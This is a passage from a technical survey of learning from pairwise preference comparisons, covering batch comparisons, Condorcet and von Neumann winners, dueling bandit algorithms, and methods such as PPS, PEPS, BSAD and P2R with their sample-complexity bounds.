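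If the learner knows the smaller gap, it only has to establish that the larger one exceeds 4.5, the value at which the two actions would be equally good. At a gap of 4.5, the rater would pick the 1 about once in 91 comparisons. If the rater never picks it in 300 comparisons, the learner can conclude with 95% confidence that the gap is larger than 4.5. This method depends on noise, because a perfect rater's choices reveal only the ranking of the outcomes.

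The other remedy, which needs no link function, is to have the rater compare batches of M trajectories by their average return, as in Sign-SZPO. If k of the M risky trajectories return 10, their average is 0.5 + 9.5k/M, which exceeds 1 when k is greater than M/19. In batches of up to 18, one return of 10 is enough to exceed 1, so with a noiseless rater the risky action wins with probability 1 − 0.9^M. This probability first exceeds one half at M = 7, where it is 0.52.

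| Batch size M | Risky action's win rate, noiseless rater | Risky action's win rate, Bradley–Terry rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 44% |
| 3 | 27% | 53% |
| 7 | 52% | 58% |
| 18 | 85% | 60% |
| 19 | 58% | 60% |
| 37 | 90% | 60% |
| 38 | 75% | 60% |

Larger batches are not always better for a noiseless rater. At M = 19, a single 10 brings the average to exactly 1, which is a tie, and the table counts ties as losses. At M = 20, a single 10 leaves the average just below 1, and the win rate is only 61%. The rate then climbs until M = 38, where two tens are no longer enough and it drops again. These drops get smaller as batches grow, and the rate eventually approaches 100%. The Bradley–Terry rater here applies the logistic function to the difference between averages, and its noise smooths out the jumps. With this rater, the right action already wins more than half of its comparisons in batches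 of three, but its win rate never rises above σ(0.45), or 61%.

Larger batches reduce the number of answers needed but can increase the number of episodes. With the Bradley–Terry rater and M = 3, the risky action's lead reaches 1.64 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, after about 730 answers and 4,400 episodes. With M = 7, it takes about 110 answers and 1,500 episodes. Raising M to 18 reduces the answers to 70 but increases the episodes to 2,500.

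Zhang and colleagues saw the same fall and rise in the number of episodes when they simulated their algorithm, BSAD, with a noiseless rater in an environment of this type. With batches of 2 or 4, BSAD settled on a worse policy, as expected from win rates of 19% and 34%. They prove that a batch size of order D²/Δ² is always enough, where D is the largest possible return and Δ is the smallest amount by which the best action in any state beats an alternative. In the example this is about 490, ignoring constants, so the general rule can give a batch size far larger than necessary.

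They argue that judging batches should not be much harder than judging single trajectories, as long as the batches are not too large. For example, a person could watch several flights by each of two drone controllers and say which flies better. That seems reasonable for seven flights. But if the risky action gave a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.001, it would need batches of 693 to win more than half of its comparisons with a noiseless rater, and hardly anyone could average that many trajectories by eye.

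### Policies that beat each other in a cycle

With three policies, there may be no overall winner at all. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen with a noiseless rater, using an environment with three actions:

- A returns 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.01 otherwise, for an average of 0.208.
- B always returns 0.02.
- C returns 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3.

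B beats A 80% of the time, and C beats B 60% of the time. C beats A only when C returns 0.5 and A returns 0.01, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so A beats C 52% of the time. Each action usually loses to one of the others, even C, which has the highest expected return. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. The winner of a knockout tournament would depend on the order of the matches.

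Bradley–Terry noise removes this cycle. The returns differ by at most 1, and the logistic curve is nearly straight over that range, so C beats both A and B, and A beats B, which matches the order of their average returns. But if all the returns were 1,000 times larger, every difference would be at least 10, the rater would almost never make a mistake, and the cycle would reappear.

To exclude such cases, Xu's team assumes that a lead in value always produces a lead in comparisons. For some constant C₀ > 0, whenever π has a higher value than π′ from a state s,

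P(π beats π′ from s) − 1/2 ≥ C₀ · (V(π) − V(π′)),

where both values are also measured from s. If C₀ is 0.25, for example, a policy that is better by 0.1 must win at least 52.5% of its comparisons. The best policy is then the Condorcet winner, and the learner can find it by counting wins.

The assumption holds if the link function is linear, because the average of a linear function is the function of the average. It also holds if transitions are deterministic and the rater picks the better trajectory with a fixed probability above one half. Xu and colleagues add that it holds under the Bradley–Terry model, but they apply the model to the values of policies. Applying it to individual trajectories, as most of the theory does, does not guarantee the assumption. In the first example, the risky action's value is higher by 0.45, but it wins only 44% of its comparisons, so no positive C₀ satisfies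 the assumption.

### Preferences that no reward explains

In Xu's cycle, the rater has a perfectly consistent reward, and the cycle arises from chance. Preferences between the trajectories themselves can also form a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three trajectories x, y, z from best to worst, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three raters prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. No reward can explain these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call this a Condorcet cycle and stress that it can arise even when every individual is consistent.

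Single raters can be inconsistent too. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people made intransitive choices. Using language models as raters instead does not avoid the problem. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that models asked to make value judgements often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of several rankings often explained these inconsistencies better than a single ranking with noise, so one model can apparently behave like a small group of raters who disagree.

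### The von Neumann winner

Without a reward there are no expected returns, so "best policy" needs another definition. Let M(τ, τ′) be the probability that the rater prefers τ to τ′, with no restrictions except that M(τ, τ′) + M(τ′, τ) = 1. A von Neumann winner is a policy π*, possibly randomized, that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy:

E[M(τ, τ′)] ≥ 1/2 for every π′, with τ drawn from π* and τ′ from π′.

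Social choice theorists have studied this idea since the 1960s under the name maximal lottery. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to dueling bandits and gave it its current name.

For the three raters above, the von Neumann winner picks each trajectory a third of the time, as in optimal rock-paper-scissors play. In a three-way cycle with unequal margins, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Xu's cycle, the margins are 60 points for B over A, 20 for C over B and 4 for A over C, so the weights are 20/84 for A, 4/84 for B and 60/84 for C, or about 24%, 5% and 71%. This mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons against each of the three.

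A von Neumann winner always exists because the comparison is a symmetric game. Two players each choose a policy, possibly at random. The first player's payoff is its chance of winning minus 1/2, and the second player's is the negative of that. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a game has a value v, meaning that the first player can guarantee a payoff of at least v and the second can keep the first from getting more. Swapping the players only flips the sign of the payoff, so v = −v and therefore v = 0. The first player therefore has a strategy whose payoff is at least 0 against anything, which means it wins at least half the time.

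If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues also point out that adding identical copies of an option doesn't affect the von Neumann winner, but can change which option wins the most pairings or has the best average win rate. However, Halpern and colleagues note that copies that differ even slightly can change the von Neumann winner, and language models produce many near-identical answers.

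### Finding it by playing a game

Wang and colleagues turn this definition into a learning method. Two players each act in an independent copy of the environment and see only their own copy. Each plays one episode, and the rater compares their trajectories. The player whose trajectory the rater prefers receives a reward of 1, the other receives 0, and there are no other rewards. In equilibrium, neither player can improve its chances of winning by changing its policy, and each player's policy is a von Neumann winner.

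If the rater looks only at the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is after a robot has worked on it, each player can run an existing algorithm for environments whose rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm must handle such changes because each player's reward depends on an opponent that is also learning. In the tabular case, finding a policy that no other policy beats more than 1/2 + ε/2 of the time takes about S²AH³/ε² episodes and as many comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The bound has no factor of κ because the learner never has to convert win rates into returns. When the rater judges whole trajectories, the team still bounds the number of episodes, but it claims efficient computation only for judgements of the final state.

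*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the symmetry of the game to replace the two players with a single policy that plays against itself. The learner samples several trajectories from its current policy, has the rater compare every pair, and rewards each trajectory by the share of the others it beats. With five trajectories, one that beats three of the other four gets 0.75. The policy then shifts towards the trajectories with higher rewards, and the steps repeat. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies along the way. On simulated control tasks, this method learned from fewer samples than a method that fits a reward model. *Towards General Preference Alignment*, a 2026 paper on image generators, applies the two-player game to diffusion models, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

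### What changes with the goal

The best argument for the von Neumann winner is that it remains meaningful when no reward function fits the preferences. A reward model trained on cyclic preferences has to rank one option first. Swamy and colleagues argue that when options are nearly tied, noise in the data determines which option ranks first, and a policy optimized for the reward then chooses it almost exclusively. When they built cyclic preferences from several groups of simulated raters, the reward-model method always produced a deterministic policy, while self-play found the mixture.

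The new goal can also serve users better on average when they want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user has a private utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and that users' comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with utility differences multiplied by β. They measure the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. For large β, this ratio is about β/2 for the von Neumann winner, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio from one comparison per user. Fitting a single reward gives a ratio of at least about β. If the policy must also stay close to a reference model, the ratio for the single-reward method can grow exponentially in β, while the guarantee for the von Neumann winner still holds.

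Even the optimal guarantee is weak, since at β = 10 it allows the policy to achieve only a fifth of the best possible average utility. The von Neumann winner also does not account for how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, a third of raters preferred A by 6 and the rest preferred B by 1.5. The von Neumann winner is B, the same choice the single Bradley–Terry model gave, although A is better on average.

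The main argument against changing the goal is that a win rate also doesn't reflect how much is at stake when outcomes depend on chance. In the opening example, the von Neumann winner is the safe action, whose expected return is 0.45 below the best possible 1.45. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 10, the von Neumann winner would be the same, but the loss would be about 100. In the example with the disaster, the von Neumann winner takes the gamble. For Xu's cycle, it is a mixture with an expected return of 0.265, while C alone has 0.3.

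Swamy and colleagues state that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. Wang and colleagues also require deterministic transitions, and these examples show that this condition is necessary. A language model writing a single reply meets it, because nothing random happens between the model's choice of words and what the rater reads. In a conversation, the user's replies are uncertain, so a policy that usually produces a slightly better conversation could win most of its comparisons even if it occasionally produces a terrible one.

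Expected return is the better goal if a consistent reward plausibly exists and rare outcomes matter. The von Neumann winner makes more sense when raters really disagree and no outcome is much worse than the others. When a reward exists, larger batches can make the two goals agree on the same policy. Once the batches are large enough for the best policy to beat every alternative more than half the time, that policy is the Condorcet winner and hence also the von Neumann winner.

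## Can the best policy be found without estimating a reward?

If the best policy wins most of its comparisons, a learner can look for it by counting wins, without estimating any trajectory's reward. This is a dueling bandit problem when there is only one decision to make. The learner can handle several steps by running a separate dueling bandit in each state.

### Choosing the next duel and knowing when to stop

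A dueling bandit has N options, and we assume here that one of them is a Condorcet winner. For each pair, the learner records the share of duels that the first option has won and puts a confidence interval around it, which narrows as answers accumulate. RUCB (relative upper confidence bound), which Zoghi and colleagues published in 2014, uses these intervals to choose the duels. Zhang and colleagues add a stopping rule:

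1. The learner lists every option that could still be the winner, meaning that the upper end of its interval is at least 1/2 against each of the others. It picks one of these at random as the champion.
2. As challenger, it picks the option whose interval against the champion reaches highest.
3. The rater compares the two, and the learner updates the interval.
4. The learner stops once some option has an interval entirely above 1/2 against every other option, and outputs that option.

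If every interval contains the true win rate, the winner always stays on the list. No other option can end the search, because its true win rate against the winner is below 1/2.

The intervals must be wide enough to stay reliable even though the learner checks them after every answer. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, test a single pair by repeating the duel until the observed win rate differs from 1/2 by more than

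c(n) = √(log(2n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of duels so far. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the observed rate is off by more than c(n) with probability at most δ/(n(n + 1)). Added up over all n, these probabilities come to δ, so the test picks the wrong option with probability at most δ, however long it runs. With δ = 0.05, the margin c(n) shrinks to the better option's true lead after roughly this many duels:

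| Better option's win rate | Duels |
|---|---|
| 88% | 38 |
| 73% | 125 |
| 60% | 860 |
| 51% | 137,000 |

If the two options are exactly tied, the test will probably never end.

### How many duels it takes

Comparing every pair of N options takes N(N − 1)/2 matches, or 120 for 16 options. A knockout tournament takes only N − 1, or 15, because each match eliminates one option. If the better option in every match has a 60% chance of winning each duel and the learner wants 95% confidence, the knockout takes about 14,000 duels, while comparing all pairs takes over 100,000. The learner finds the best option as long as that option wins its own matches, so mistakes in matches between other options don't matter, and neither do cycles among them. Wang and Ding require more confidence in later rounds to keep the best option's total risk of elimination below δ. This adds few duels because later rounds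 have fewer matches.

Their full algorithm arranges several knockouts along a tree. Its expected number of duels is at most of order

(N/Δ²) · (log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ)),

where Δ is the smallest lead in any pair, measured as the win rate minus 1/2. They also prove that when every lead equals Δ, any algorithm needs at least order (N/Δ²) · log(1/δ), so only the log(1/Δ) term separates the two bounds. In their simulations, the tree took 10% to 20% more duels than a plain knockout. They use it because it also serves learners with other goals.

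The weakness of this guarantee is that Δ includes the leads between losers. Two nearly tied losers that meet in an early round can take up most of the duels, even though it doesn't matter which one advances. With the winner's lead fixed at 0.30, the average number of duels in the simulations grew about 4.6-fold each time Δ halved. If the winner is known to lead every rival by at least g, capping each test at log(4/δ)/(2g²) duels avoids this problem, but such a g is rarely known in advance. For g = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the cap ends even a tie within 220 duels.

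The winner's lead can also be tiny, and then the learner may need fewer duels if it rules out the losers instead. Suppose one of 100 options beats each of the others only 51% of the time. Confirming those 99 leads directly takes on the order of 99/0.01² × log(1/δ) duels, or about 3 million at δ = 0.05. But suppose each loser also loses 90% of its duels against each of ten other losers. An option that loses to any other more than half the time can't be the Condorcet winner. So if a winner is guaranteed to exist, the learner can find one strong opponent for each loser and output the only option left.

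Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out the cost of this route. Let each loser i have sᵢ opponents that beat it by a lead of at least gᵢ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of duels is the sum of two parts:

- finding strong opponents, which takes Σᵢ N/(sᵢgᵢ²), plus log(1/δ) times the largest single term in that sum
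- confirming that they really win, which takes log(1/δ) · Σᵢ 1/gᵢ²

In the example, this gives about 8,200 duels. If each loser had only one strong opponent, it would be about 66,000, most of them used for searching. The algorithm doesn't need sᵢ or gᵢ as inputs, and its guarantee is the smaller of the direct and indirect numbers of duels.

Saad and colleagues prove lower bounds that match their algorithm's upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The proof rearranges the table of win rates so that the positions of the strong opponents are unpredictable. One of the logarithmic factors is raised to the sixth power, which in theory could cancel even a 300-fold saving. In simulations with up to 900 options, however, the number of comparisons their algorithm needed grew more slowly than it did for the other two methods.

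If each option has a fixed reward and the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the indirect route offers no such saving, because every loser's strongest opponent is the winner. But under this model, a duel between A and C and another between C and B together give information about how A compares with B. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses this to decide how to divide the duels among the pairs. It treats the division as a game against an adversary who picks the loser that is easiest to mistake for the winner. As δ approaches zero, the expected number of duels matches the theoretical minimum, including the constant. When one of two options wins 60% of their duels, that minimum is about log(1/δ)/0.020, or roughly 150 duels at δ = 0.05, compared with 860 for the test above. But the algorithm has to fit a hidden utility to each option, which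 amounts to estimating a reward.

### Finding the winner while losing little

In ordinary bandits, keeping cumulative regret low conflicts with identifying the best option. Duels reduce this conflict because the learner can pair its current favourite with a challenger. How much this helps depends on how regret is defined. Under weak regret, a duel adds no regret if it includes the winner, which suits a service that shows users two results when only one has to be good. Under strong regret, a duel adds no regret only if the winner is compared with itself.

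Wang and Ding's algorithm for weak regret first identifies a likely winner, then keeps testing this favourite against all the others. If any challengers appear to beat it, they and the favourite play a tournament to decide the next favourite. Once the favourite is the true winner, weak regret comes only from tournaments triggered by false alarms, which the learner makes rarer with each round of tests. The same algorithm therefore achieves both identification and an expected weak regret that stays finite however long it runs, with a regret bound of the same order as the number of duels needed for identification.

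Under strong regret, however, every informative duel adds regret, so the learner has to stop testing at some point and play its favourite against itself. When the number of rounds T is known, Wang and Ding's method has expected strong regret of order (N/Δ²) · log T for fixed Δ. In a simulation with 256 options and 100,000 rounds, it did better than all the specialised algorithms they tried, but a version not given T did worse than two of them. The guarantee is for expected regret, and in rare cases the learner can pick the wrong favourite and incur regret in almost every remaining round.

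### Working backwards from the last step

With many steps, a learner could treat each policy as one option in a large dueling bandit. But ten states with four actions each already allow 4¹⁰ policies, about a million. PPS (preference-based policy search), the first of two algorithms by Xu and colleagues, instead runs ten small bandits with four options each. It requires a simulator that can start an episode from any state, and it works like this:

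1. Start at the last step. In each state there, duel the actions and keep the winner.
2. Go back one step. To duel actions a and a′ in a state s, start two runs from s, one with a and one with a′. In both, follow the actions already chosen for the later steps.
3. Have the rater compare the two runs from s onwards, and repeat until the dueling bandit finds the better action.
4. Continue until the first step.

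The learner works backwards because the value of a first move depends on the moves that follow it. A move that leads to a state with one excellent and one terrible option will look terrible if the learner doesn't yet know which option to take. Working backwards also keeps the win rates in each duel fixed, because the policy for later moves no longer changes.

This order also shows which move earned the reward in the two-step example with left and right moves. PPS first compares L with R at the second step, where R is better by 1 and wins 73% of the time. Then it compares LR with RR, which differ only in the first move, and RR also wins 73% of the time. With the test above and a 5% total risk of error, each stage takes about 133 duels.

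PPS's guarantee assumes that a lead in value always produces a proportional lead in win rate, with some constant C₀. The final policy's shortfall in value is the sum over the H steps of how far its action falls short of the best one at that step, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. The total therefore stays below ε if the shortfall at each step is below ε/H. A shortfall of ε/H in value corresponds to a lead of C₀ε/H in win rate, which a good dueling bandit detects with about A·H²/ε² comparisons, leaving out C₀. There are S states in total, so the whole search takes about H²SA/ε² comparisons. Each comparison uses two runs of at most H steps, so the number of steps is of order H³SA/ε².

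With S = 10 states counted over all steps, A = 4, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, PPS needs 100,000 comparisons and 500,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Xu and colleagues scale rewards so that the best policy's value is at most 1, which makes ε a tenth of the range. The lower bounds are SA/ε² = 4,000 comparisons and HSA/ε² = 20,000 steps, both smaller by a factor of H² = 25. These bounds come from reinforcement learning with rewards, so they don't show that learning from comparisons inherently needs more data. The omitted constant could also be large, since it multiplies the number of comparisons by 16 if C₀ = 0.25.

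### Reaching states without a simulator

Without a simulator, the learner must find its own way to each state before it can hold a duel there. Xu and colleagues' second algorithm, PEPS (preference-based exploration and policy search), does this with an artificial reward. It still goes backwards through the steps, and for each state s it does the following:

1. Define a reward of 1 for reaching s and 0 for everything else. The learner can calculate this itself, because it sees the states.
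2. Run EULER, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, on this reward, so that it reaches s more and more reliably.
3. On reaching s, take the first action to be compared and follow the policy already found to the end. On the next visit, do the same with the second action.
4. After two such visits, ask the rater to compare the two stretches from s onwards, and pass the answer to the dueling bandit for s.

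The learner can ignore states that are very hard to reach. If every policy reaches a state with probability below ε/(2S), a wrong action there lowers the policy's value by at most that much, because values lie between 0 and 1. Wrong actions in all such states together lower it by at most ε/2. In the numerical example, the learner can ignore any state that no policy reaches in more than 0.5% of episodes.

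PEPS comes in two versions. The first requires the same accuracy in every state, so it can stop the duels in a state once they reach that accuracy. The second runs a fixed number of episodes for each state and uses every visit for duels. Its choices are therefore more accurate in states that are easy to reach, where mistakes matter more. Its error in a state that the learner can reach only 1% of the time can be ten times larger than in a state the learner can always reach.

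| Method | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPS, with simulator | H²SA/ε² = 100,000 | H³SA/ε² = 500,000 |
| PEPS, equal accuracy everywhere | H²SA/ε² = 100,000 | H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε = 100 million |
| PEPS, all visits used | HS²A/ε² = 200,000 | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε = 51 million |
| Lower bound | SA/ε² = 4,000 | HSA/ε² = 20,000 |

Without a simulator, the bound on steps in the first version is 200 times as large, but the bound on comparisons is unchanged. Almost all the extra steps therefore require no rater, which may be acceptable when people answer the comparisons and computing is cheap.

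Xu and colleagues present the two versions as a trade-off between steps and comparisons, and compare only the first terms of the step bounds. In this example, the first term is 50 million steps for the first version and 1 million for the second. But both bounds also have a second term of 50 million steps, for learning to reach the states, so the second version reduces the total by only about half. In the second version, the first term is larger than the second only when ε is below 1/(S²H), which is 0.002 here.

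In experiments, PEPS did better than this suggests. Xu's team tested it on a 4 × 4 grid and on random environments with 20 states, with budgets of only two to eight episodes per state. On the grid, it almost always found the exact best policy when answers were nearly noiseless, but did no better than the other methods when answers were very noisy. In the random environments, it beat two earlier methods, including the posterior-sampling method of Novoseller and colleagues, by more than two standard deviations. The team replaced EULER with a faster algorithm and let PEPS hold duels in whatever state it reached, so these results don't test the exact procedure in the theorems.

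### BSAD

PEPS fixes the exploration budget in advance, even if the duels in some state are easy to settle. BSAD (batched sequential action dueling), by Zhang and colleagues, adapts its effort to the environment and looks for the exact best policy. It also works backwards through the steps, and while it settles step h, each episode has three parts.

Up to step h, the learner explores without any reward. Each action in each state has a score that starts at 1 and falls as the learner takes that action more often. The learner always takes the action with the highest score. Scores at earlier steps also depend on how rarely the learner has visited the states that follow, which leads it to neglected states at step h. BSAD explores for all the states at step h at once, whereas PEPS targets one state at a time.

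At step h, the learner runs RUCB on the actions, but compares them in batches. It takes the champion action on M visits to the state and the challenger on the next M, then asks the rater which batch has the higher average return. From step h + 1 to the end, it follows the actions already found.

A state is finished when one action's confidence intervals lie above 1/2 against all the others. When every state at step h is finished, the learner moves to step h − 1. The number of episodes is at most of order

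SA³H³ · M · log(1/δ) / (Δ̄ · p)²,

leaving out constants and other logarithms. Here S is the number of states at each step. The other terms are as follows:

- M is the batch size, since each answer uses 2M visits.
- Δ̄ is the smallest lead in batch comparisons. If the best action's batches win at least 60% of the time in every state and against every alternative, Δ̄ = 0.1.
- p measures how hard the states are to reach. For each state, take the policy that reaches it most often and the probability that it does so. The smallest of these probabilities is p.
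- A³ has two sources. RUCB may have to duel every pair of actions, which gives A², and exploration adds another factor of A.
- H³ comes from adding up the cost of exploration, which grows like h², over the H steps.

This bound is instance-dependent because Δ̄ and p describe the particular environment rather than the worst possible one. It also explains why an intermediate batch size works best. With a noiseless rater and M = 7, the risky action from the earlier example wins 52% of comparisons, so M/Δ̄² is about 15,000. With M = 18, it wins 85%, and M/Δ̄² falls to about 150. With M = 37, it wins 90%, but each answer uses twice as many episodes, so M/Δ̄² rises to about 235.

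Because BSAD looks for the exact best policy, it is sensitive to details that PEPS can ignore. It can't finish a step until it has finished every state in that step, including states that hardly matter. If no policy reaches some state more than 1% of the time, 1/p² is at least 10,000. Two nearly equal actions in a single state can also delay the whole algorithm.

BSAD can handle returns that are not sums of single-step rewards. It requires only that a single deterministic policy be best from every state at every step. It could suit a conversation whose quality depends on the whole exchange, provided the state includes everything the best next reply depends on.

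### Is it almost no harder than learning from rewards?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is almost no harder than learning from rewards. Part of their evidence is their simulation of a choice between a risky and a safe action, where the largest return was D = 10. Once the batches were large enough, BSAD performed almost as well as Q-learning, a standard method that uses the rewards. It beat P2R, Wang and colleagues' method for converting comparisons into approximate rewards, and it beat a batched version of PEPS at every exploration budget tested. BSAD ran in 171 milliseconds, compared with 1,090 for Q-learning and 5,898 for P2R.

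But the experiment is a narrow test. The environment has only one real decision with two actions, so growth on the order of A³ barely shows. The rater never makes a mistake, and the batch size has to suit the environment. If P2R also received error-free answers, it was at a disadvantage, because answers without noise don't reveal the size of reward gaps.

The theoretical case rests on a resemblance between two bounds. Once M is of order D²/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest gap in value between the best action and an alternative, Δ̄ is close to its maximum of 1/2. BSAD then needs on the order of SA³H³D²/(Δ²p²) episodes. Zhang's team compares this with a bound of SAH³/(Δ²p) for MOCA, which Wagenmaker and colleagues designed for learning from rewards. Both bounds contain 1/Δ², but BSAD's is larger by a factor of A²D²/p. When the return is a sum of H rewards between 0 and 1, D equals H, so this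 factor is 800 for A = 4, H = 5 and p = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the extra polynomial factors in A and H, but a factor of 800 in such a small problem is hard to describe as "almost no harder".

These are upper bounds, so the true difference may be much smaller. One factor of A looks avoidable, since a knockout needs a number of duels proportional to A, while RUCB's bound grows as A². The exploration term also looks loose. For a state that the learner can reach half the time, it allows up to SAH²/p² = 4,000 episodes per visit, but a learner that already knew how to reach the state would need two on average. But methods that use rewards are improving as well. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for learning from rewards. Its number of episodes is optimal as δ approaches zero, and it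 avoids MOCA's poor dependence on log(1/δ).

The assumption about the rater is a more serious problem than the exponents. The proof guarantees that the best action wins its comparisons once M, the number of trajectories in each batch, reaches 8D²/Δ², which is 20,000 when D = 5 and Δ = 0.1. The rater must always correctly identify the batch with the higher average. At four seconds per pair, about the pace of Christiano's contractors, watching the two batches for a single comparison would take 22 hours. A rater could average so many trajectories reliably only by scoring each one and adding up the scores, and a learner that could see those scores wouldn't need comparisons. Smaller batches often work, but the learner can't know in advance which size is enough.

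Assuming an errorless rater also greatly understates the number of episodes needed. At the guaranteed batch size, the best action wins at least 98% of its comparisons, so the number of answers needed hardly depends on Δ. If the rater instead applies the Bradley–Terry model to the batch averages, the better action wins only about σ(0.1), or 52.5%, of comparisons at Δ = 0.1, however large the batches are. The factor 1/Δ̄² rises from about 4 to 1,600. In general this factor grows like 1/Δ², and a batch size of order D²/Δ² multiplies it by another 1/Δ². The number of episodes therefore grows like 1/Δ⁴ and no longer resembles the number needed to learn from rewards. Zhang and colleagues correctly note that their analysis extends to other link functions by redefining Δ̄, but the conversion to 1/Δ² no longer holds.

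PPS avoids this difficulty because its rater compares single trajectories and can make mistakes. It relies instead on its assumption about leads in value. Counting wins therefore requires either a rater who can average or an assumption that rules out cases like the risky action.

All three algorithms are also limited to small state spaces, because they run separate duels in every state and can't use the results from one state to learn about another. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) can be in 2.5 billion states after writing two of them. Zhang and Ying's Sign-SZPO adjusts a policy's parameters directly, so it doesn't need a table of states, but it may not find the best policy. Estimating a reward function is another way to share information between states. If the function depends on features that many states share, one comparison can change the learner's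 estimates for states it has never visited.

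## What does estimating a reward from comparisons cost?

A reward estimate lets the learner apply what it finds out about one trajectory to many others. Most of the theory assumes that each trajectory τ has d known features, φ(τ), and that its return is a weighted sum of them:

r(τ) = ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + θ_dφ_d(τ).

For a self-driving car, the features might be the journey time and the number of times the car braked hard. The learner then estimates only the d weights in θ, however many states there are. In a tabular environment, the features can count the visits to each state-action pair, which gives d = SA.

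### Converting comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues leave the exploring to an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their P2R (preference-to-reward) interface supplies the rewards that this algorithm expects. P2R first runs a random policy once to get a reference trajectory τ₀. It also keeps a set of plausible reward functions, which at first contains every function the designers allow. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R does the following:

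1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise, it computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every plausible reward function. If the results agree to within a small tolerance, it returns one of them without consulting the rater.
3. If they disagree, the rater compares τ with τ₀ m times. P2R converts the share of wins into a gap, using the link function, and returns this gap as the label.
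4. It then discards the reward functions that fit the measured gaps poorly.

The labels are gaps to τ₀ instead of returns, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

In the two-step example, suppose τ₀ is LL and L is known to earn 0, but R's reward at each step is unknown. P2R first runs RL. The plausible gaps between RL and LL range from 0 to 1, so the rater has to compare the two. RL wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1, and measuring that gap to within 0.1 takes about 510 answers. Comparing LR with LL takes another 510. When P2R then runs RR, all the remaining reward functions give a gap near 2, so P2R labels it without a comparison. It can then run any number of further episodes without the rater.

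The cost therefore depends on how often the plausible rewards disagree. Wang and colleagues bound this with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which each one can still surprise a learner that knows the rewards of the earlier ones. For linear rewards it is about d. Each of these trajectories takes on the order of κ²d/g² comparisons, where g is the largest reward error that the algorithm can tolerate. The theorem therefore has two parts:

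- The number of episodes is the same as the algorithm would need with true rewards.
- The number of comparisons is of order κ²d²/g², which depends on the reward class and the accuracy but not on how many episodes the algorithm runs.

Two simpler approaches each do worse in one of these respects. If the rater judges every episode, the number of comparisons grows with the number of episodes, and training has to pause for each answer. If the learner estimates the whole reward function before it looks for a policy, it has to explore everything that might matter. Wang and colleagues note that without a good existing dataset, this is at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

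### How small are the extra costs?

Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can replace rewards "with small or no extra costs". This is right for the number of episodes, but the number of comparisons needed depends on κ², or 1/α² in their notation, where α is the smallest slope of the link function.

Their result for tabular environments gives bounds of H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons. The rater compares single state-action pairs, whose rewards differ by at most 1, so κ is only about 5. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 5 and ε = 0.5 (a tenth of the range of returns), the bounds are still 20,000 episodes and 4 million comparisons, ignoring constants. If the rater judges whole trajectories instead, κ is 150 at H = 5, and κ² rises from 26 to about 23,000. At H = 10, κ² is nearly 500 million.

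Whole trajectories also require a base algorithm that can learn from one number per episode. Wang and colleagues use OMLE, and the number of comparisons then grows as d³. They reduce this to d by building the comparisons directly into OMLE, but the number then also depends on how complicated the transitions are.

The fixed reference makes large gaps likely. A random policy usually produces a poor reference trajectory, so the comparisons become more one-sided as the algorithm improves. Suppose H = 10 and τ₀ returns 2. Measuring the gap of 7 between τ₀ and a trajectory that returns 9 to within 0.1 takes about 110,000 answers. Comparing the same trajectory with one that returns 8 takes about 510 answers for the same precision. Shi and colleagues also compare everything with a fixed reference policy, but they suggest using an approved policy or a pretrained model, which should keep the gaps smaller.

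The exponential factor may therefore come from the choice of comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues this for language models, where earlier work conjectured that the factor might be unavoidable. It presents SE-POPO, an algorithm whose guarantee does not grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

P2R also needs m independent answers about the same two trajectories. One person who sees the same pair 500 times will mostly repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to having a rater rank many trajectories at once. One ranking of K trajectories could replace about K/2 comparisons, but only if the rater ranked many copies of the same two trajectories independently, which they consider improbable. Using many raters avoids the repetition, but they must all share one reward function.

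### Choosing the most informative pair

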